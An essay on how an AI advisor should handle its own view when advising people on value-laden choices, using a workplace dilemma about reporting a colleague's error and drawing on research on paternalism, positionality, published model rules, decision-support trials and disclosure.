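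These figures support using a model judge instead of a single online worker, but they don't show that the judge is right. Some workers may have been careless, and others may have disagreed about what respecting a user's agency requires. If the disagreement is about values, averaging the answers hides it. In the college audit, one coder might see "your parents would miss you" as a relevant consideration and another as pressure. Reporting how coders divided on such answers would tell readers more than a single score, especially if the coders included students and parents as well as researchers.

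## What should an advisor do with its own view?

Researchers can measure how strongly a model's view steers its advice, but a developer can't tell from that how strongly it should. A model could follow the user's values, challenge the user, withhold a verdict, or state its view openly and take responsibility for it. There are good arguments for all four approaches, and an ordinary problem at work shows where they conflict.

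Suppose an employee at an accounting firm discovers that a colleague sent a client a report with a wrong figure. The colleague is still on probation and has asked her to keep quiet. She tells a model that loyalty matters a great deal to her, that the mistake is probably harmless and that she is leaning towards saying nothing. Then she asks whether she should report the mistake.

### Helping her to be loyal

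The best argument for following her values is that the decision is hers. She will live with the consequences, and she knows the people involved, while the model has read one paragraph about them. A model that took her loyalty as given might help her persuade the colleague to correct the figure himself.

Overriding the employee's values for her own good would be paternalistic. Hofmann (2026), in *Artificial autonomy and algorithmic paternalism*, applies the concept to AI and distinguishes weak from strong paternalism. Weak paternalism interferes with how a person pursues their goals, while strong paternalism interferes with the goals themselves because they seem mistaken or confused. A model would be questioning the employee's means if it warned her that a cover-up could lead to her colleague losing his job, and her ends if it told her that loyalty has no place at work.

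The employee can ignore either argument, so open disagreement is at most a mild form of interference. Influence that she doesn't notice is more worrying. Hofmann also points out that algorithmic paternalism seems to have no "pater", someone who intends the influence and can answer for it. A push towards reporting the mistake might serve her, her employer or the AI company's wish to avoid blame, and she would have no one to ask which.

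It may also be unclear which of her values the model should follow. She may want to avoid an awkward conversation today but also to be an honest person. *AI and Agency* (Iyer, Xu and colleagues, 2026) draws on psychological research that separates the long-term preferences people express from immediate desires they often regret. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) expresses the hope that AI agents could make a similar distinction, between fleeting wants and values that users would endorse on reflection. But it warns that a system trying to infer someone's "true" values could project arbitrary interpretations onto them. A model that decided the employee "really" valued honesty would be following its own values and attributing them to her.

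The model could instead ask the employee what she means by loyalty. She might mean that it requires her to keep a secret, or to keep her colleague out of worse trouble. Those meanings would lead her to different actions, and a question could help her see that. *Empowering Patient Autonomy* (Allen, Levy and Wilkinson, 2025) argues that this kind of help is part of autonomy and not a threat to it, because people rarely decide alone and often need support to "give precision" to their values. But the paper is about patients consenting to treatment. In its proposal, a doctor talks to the patient both before and after the model does, whereas the employee has nobody to notice if the model asks a leading question.

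### Questioning her conclusion

The strongest reason to challenge the employee is that the client may rely on the wrong figure and has no part in the conversation. Even a perfect account of the employee's values would leave out the client's interests. Raising those interests for the client's sake is not paternalistic in the usual sense, because the model's aim is not to protect the employee from herself. However, Hofmann also lists "moral paternalism", which covers influence justified by improving someone's moral behaviour.

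A model can question her plan without questioning her loyalty. It might say, "If you want to protect him, go with him to your manager now, before the client finds the error." There is some evidence that people welcome this kind of reply. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, 121 people in the US and UK read replies from three AI advisors to eight everyday dilemmas, then chose which one they would rather ask. One advisor shared the values that mattered most to the person but recommended the opposite of what those values seemed to favour. It received 40% of the choices. The other two, one matching only the person's decision and one matching both decision and values, received roughly 30% each.

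The researchers inferred each person's favoured decision from a general questionnaire about values rather than asking what the person wanted to do, so some of the "opposite" recommendations may have been what people hoped to hear. The preference also weakened when participants considered new tasks. The share who wanted none of the advisors rose from 12% for tasks where they would consult one to 38% for tasks where it would act on their behalf, so people may enjoy arguing with an advisor without trusting it to act for them.

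### Leaving out the verdict

A model could list the considerations without giving its own view. This idea underlies Sturgeon and colleagues' test of whether models defer important decisions. They assume that people shouldn't rely on current models for a consequential decision in a single brief exchange, partly because doing so could reduce "sourcehood", the extent to which a person is the ultimate source of their own actions. Scale is another argument for this approach, since a widely used model with strong opinions about reporting mistakes could affect thousands of offices, while a colleague with the same opinions affects only one.

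However, advice without a verdict can still carry the advisor's view. Models often criticise a user's position without disclosing their own, and Rahman and colleagues found that conversations without a recommendation still shifted the priorities people reported. In the employee's case, the selection of considerations could also be slanted. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) reports that three models strongly promoted personal autonomy across many kinds of dilemma, except in one about challenging a manager, where they were more deferential than international survey data on values would predict. The paper suggests this is because professional training text often carries a norm of staying professional. These scores come from a single model judge, because another judge's scores varied too little to use. Still, a list of considerations written for the accounting firm could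 favour deference to the hierarchy without recommending anything.

An advisor can also mislead by withholding its view. If a wrong figure could make a client underpay tax, a balanced list of pros and cons might suggest that reporting the error is a matter of preference.

### Saying where the advice comes from

If a model can't avoid having a slant, it could at least make the slant visible. Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues (2026) give an argument for this in *From Bias to Positionality*. They point out that bias means deviation from a standard. A law or a benchmark can supply the standard for a system that makes decisions about people. But there is no agreed standard for how much loyalty to a colleague should count against a client's interests, so calling advice on that question biased doesn't explain what is wrong with it.

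Murray-Rust and colleagues propose the term positionality, from feminist philosophy of knowledge, for the position from which someone speaks. AI companies tend to present their models as having no position. A philosopher has argued that models speak from everywhere, since they contain traces of so many people's identities. Murray-Rust and colleagues reply that a model has a particular position, which builds up in layers from the training text, the later tuning, the system prompt, the application and the conversation.

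Positionality should not replace the concept of bias altogether. If a model told women to keep quiet about a mistake and men to report the same one, it would fail the standard of equal treatment, and "bias" would be the right word. The lower salary targets for women are another example. Murray-Rust and colleagues accept that researchers can measure bias in limited situations. Positionality is more useful for describing the weight a model gives to loyalty in its advice to everyone.

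A model stating its position might say, "I lean towards telling your manager, because I give the client more weight than you have. Many people would put loyalty first, and you know him better than I do." The employee can then see which premise to dispute. But a model can't take responsibility for the view as a friend could, since it won't be in the office next week and nobody can hold it to account. Murray-Rust and colleagues themselves deny that models are accountable speakers. The company that trained the model, or the business that wrote its instructions, would have to answer for the position.

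An advisor that states its view openly could also have too much influence. Murray-Rust and colleagues describe a "credibility excess", in which people treat models as more authoritative than they should. In the footbridge experiment, a recommendation without reasons moved people about as much as one with reasons. Someone who is unsure what to do may take "I lean towards" as an authoritative answer.

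The four positions are partly compatible, because one answer can ask what she means by loyalty, mention the client and admit a leaning. They conflict if she understands all this and still doesn't think the client matters enough. The model could then follow her values and help her stay silent, or keep challenging her. A reasonable compromise would be to state the objection once, say that it rests on a value judgment, and not raise it again in another form. The model would need to be firmer if the mistake could seriously hurt someone, because her loyalty doesn't entitle her to accept that risk for someone else.

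### What OpenAI asks of its models

Developers publish rules on how their models should behave. OpenAI's are called the Model Spec, and *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a major revision on October 29, 2026. The company wants models to understand people's intentions and values well enough to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. The rules now centre on five values: care, human agency, honesty and transparency, minimising harm, and faithfulness to what people intend.

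Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises the values in OpenAI's Model Spec. Faithfulness, which OpenAI calls the foundation, involves "understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them". Supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Care includes considering the circumstances of everyone affected and following relevant social and professional norms.

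At the accounting firm, these values support different responses. Faithfulness and agency favour helping the employee act on her loyalty, while care means also considering the client and the professional norm of correcting errors. Honesty and transparency require a model to be truthful about its knowledge, actions and doubts. That would rule out denying that its advice is slanted, but it doesn't clearly require the model to volunteer an opinion. On these definitions alone, a model could go along with the employee, challenge her or decline to judge, and any of these could be defended as applying the Spec.

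OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which predates the revision, narrows the choice somewhat. It explained that benefiting humanity was OpenAI's goal, not one the company wanted models to pursue autonomously. OpenAI wanted models to follow a chain of command made up of the Spec and the applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, and gave respect for human autonomy as a reason. On that reasoning, a model may tell the employee about the client's interests but should not covertly steer her for the client's sake. The revised Spec keeps the chain of command in updated form.

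Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that in many of the added examples, several considerations all support the same answer, so the examples don't show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. An example about a colleague who hid a dangerous fault would have this weakness, because safety, honesty and professional duty would all favour reporting him. If the error were small and the user sincerely wanted to be loyal, the answer would depend much more on the model's judgment.

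Published rules also describe what a company intends, which can differ from what its models do. Murray-Rust and colleagues distinguish both from the position of the people who made the system. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report drawing on Reuters, OpenAI acknowledged that its current models do not yet fully reflect the revised Spec and said it was exploring new training methods. The report compares the approach to Anthropic's use of a written "constitution" of principles, which guides its models and makes the values shaping them more transparent. Users can learn from a constitution what a company is aiming for, but they need audits to find out whether the model's advice matches it.

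### Comments on the user's own reasons

An assistant's design can also determine how prominent its view is. In *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared two designs with 21 people, who used both while managing a portfolio on a simulated trading platform. RecommendAI suggested funds to buy. ExtendAI asked people to write down their plans and reasons, then added its comments to their text in bold.

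ExtendAI fitted better into people's own thinking and led to slightly better outcomes. RecommendAI gave them more new ideas and took less mental effort. Participants split about evenly on which they preferred overall, depending on their personality, expertise and way of making decisions. The study had only 21 participants, so the small difference in outcomes is weak evidence that one design is better. The split in preference is more informative, since it suggests that many people would not choose the assistant that makes them do more of the thinking.

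ExtendAI has a particular advantage on questions of values because the user writes the first reason. The employee might write, "He would do the same for me," and the model might comment that the client could act on the wrong figure. She would see her reason and the model's objection side by side. But the model would still choose which gaps in her reasoning to point out. The study also can't show whether people kept their own priorities, because they all invested for the same imaginary person, a cautious 40-year-old with about ten years to invest.

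### When a single recommendation did better

Many designers assume that less directive advice protects people's judgment, because someone who receives options must still choose between them. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 228 US critical care physicians. Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and doctors treating it must decide how much fluid and how much blood-pressure-raising medication to give.

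The AI in this experiment, which was not a language model, compared each patient with similar past patients, estimated the risk of death under twelve combinations of fluid and medication, and ranked the combinations. In the records of 6,928 patients, its recommendations were associated with better results overall than the original doctors' decisions, but it did significantly worse in some kinds of complex cases.

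The experiment used six complex cases. The researchers randomly assigned physicians to see the single best-ranked treatment, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid. Each physician also decided one case without AI. Five sepsis experts had rated every possible treatment in advance, so the researchers could count how often physicians chose an optimal one.

| What the AI showed | Physicians chose an optimal treatment | Expected if they had always followed the AI |
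|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians given a single recommendation did significantly better than those given options to avoid. The difference between a single recommendation and options to consider could be due to chance, and no format differed significantly from having no AI.

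The single recommendation was usually poor, yet physicians who saw it did far better than they would have by always following it. They chose the exact treatment it named in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% for unaided physicians, and were about as likely to do so when it was poor as when it was good. But when it was poor, they also tended to choose a treatment one step away in fluid or medication, and these nearby treatments were much more likely to be optimal than those further away. Sivaraman and colleagues call this "advice adaptation".

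Physicians who received options to consider seemed less able to judge the advice. They chose one of the listed treatments in 38.5% of decisions, up from 15.6% without AI, and were no better at distinguishing good lists from poor ones. Some found the conflicting suggestions confusing. Physicians who received poor advice about which options to avoid turned away from good treatments. A list can therefore limit people's thinking as much as a recommendation does, and a single clear proposal may give an expert a specific claim to argue against. One physician wrote that the AI made them think longer because it felt as if someone were judging the decision. Only seven participants said the AI prompted them to think harder, but five of them had seen a single recommendation.

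The result doesn't justify telling the employee what to do. Critical care physicians have the training to correct a bad recommendation, and they can adjust the amounts of fluid and medication. Reporting a colleague has a few alternatives, such as talking to him first, but the employee would have to think of them herself. There is also no panel of experts who can score her decision. The trial measured whether physicians chose well by an agreed standard, not whether the advice changed what they cared about. "Options to avoid" is also an odd kind of non-directive advice, since it tells people what not to do. But the trial does undermine the assumption that replacing a recommendation with a list makes people more independent.

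### A confidential go-between

A different approach is to specify whom the model must serve. A fiduciary, such as a lawyer or trustee, has a duty to act in another person's interests. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, Yang and Nyarko (2026) gave a version of this role to GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model. It acted as a neutral intermediary to whom both sides could safely reveal private information, rather than advising one user against another.

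In the experiment, 344 people negotiated in pairs over the sale of a web address. Once pairs in the treatment group had agreed on a deal, GPT-4.1 interviewed the buyer and seller separately about their interests and then proposed a revised agreement. The revision took effect only if both accepted it, which happened in 65 of 75 pairs. People in this group rated their satisfaction with the final agreement at 5.64 out of 7, compared with 4.90 in the control group, whose original deals stood.

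The model's proposals left the price unchanged in 73 of the 75 pairs. They added other terms, such as when the buyer would pay and who would handle the transfer. Only 16% of these pairs' own agreements had covered anything beyond the price.

Yang and Nyarko take the high acceptance rate as a sign that the new deals made at least one side better off without harming the other. But they measured satisfaction, not actual gains, and the control group had no second conversation, so the attention alone may have pleased people. GPT-4.1 could also suggest terms during the interviews, so while some participants may have discovered an interest they already had, others may have accepted a priority the model supplied. Yang and Nyarko can't distinguish these cases, and they didn't test the same model without the fiduciary role. Participants' most visible protection was their right to reject the proposal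 and keep the original deal.

Lawyers disagree about whether AI companies could be fiduciaries. Critics cited by Yang and Nyarko argue that a company can't be loyal to its users and its shareholders at once, while defenders reply that the law already governs people with duties to several parties. Even if a model were perfectly loyal to the employee and never secretly served her employer, its loyalty wouldn't settle what she values or how much she owes the client.

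### Would disclosure help?

Developers could leave the advice as it is and tell users about its source, but the evidence for general notices is discouraging. Investors who knew that their bank had an interest in their choice followed its chatbot about as much as other investors did, and telling people that advice came from an AI didn't reduce its effect on their judgments. A value label like the one proposed for clinical models would give users more information, but it would cover the model's usual leanings, not the specific reply the employee is reading.

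Social scientists sometimes publish positionality statements, which explain their relationship to their subject and the people they study. Murray-Rust and colleagues describe a proposal by Conti and Seele for an AI version, in which programmers would state their assumptions and political leanings. Such a statement can include only what developers notice about themselves or find in the system, so a company might sincerely report that it values independence while its model advises people to defer to their managers.

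The most useful disclosure for the employee would be a sentence in the answer itself, such as "This depends on putting the client before your colleague." Unlike the notice about the bank's bonus, it states the premise she needs to check. The bank experiment didn't test such a sentence. Researchers could test whether it works by adding it to half of otherwise identical answers and seeing whether people who put loyalty first become more likely to reject the recommendation, while people who put the client first do not.

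Disclosure also works better for people who can get advice elsewhere. If the accounting firm supplies the assistant and has instructed it to hide mistakes from clients, a notice would let the employee discount the advice. But she might not be allowed to show a client's report to any other assistant. *Brave New World?*, which discusses AI systems that help consumers choose, supports freedom of choice but argues that deceptive or manipulative systems also require legal safeguards. Where staff have to use an assistant, a rule against such hidden instructions would protect both the employee and the client, who will never see the notice.
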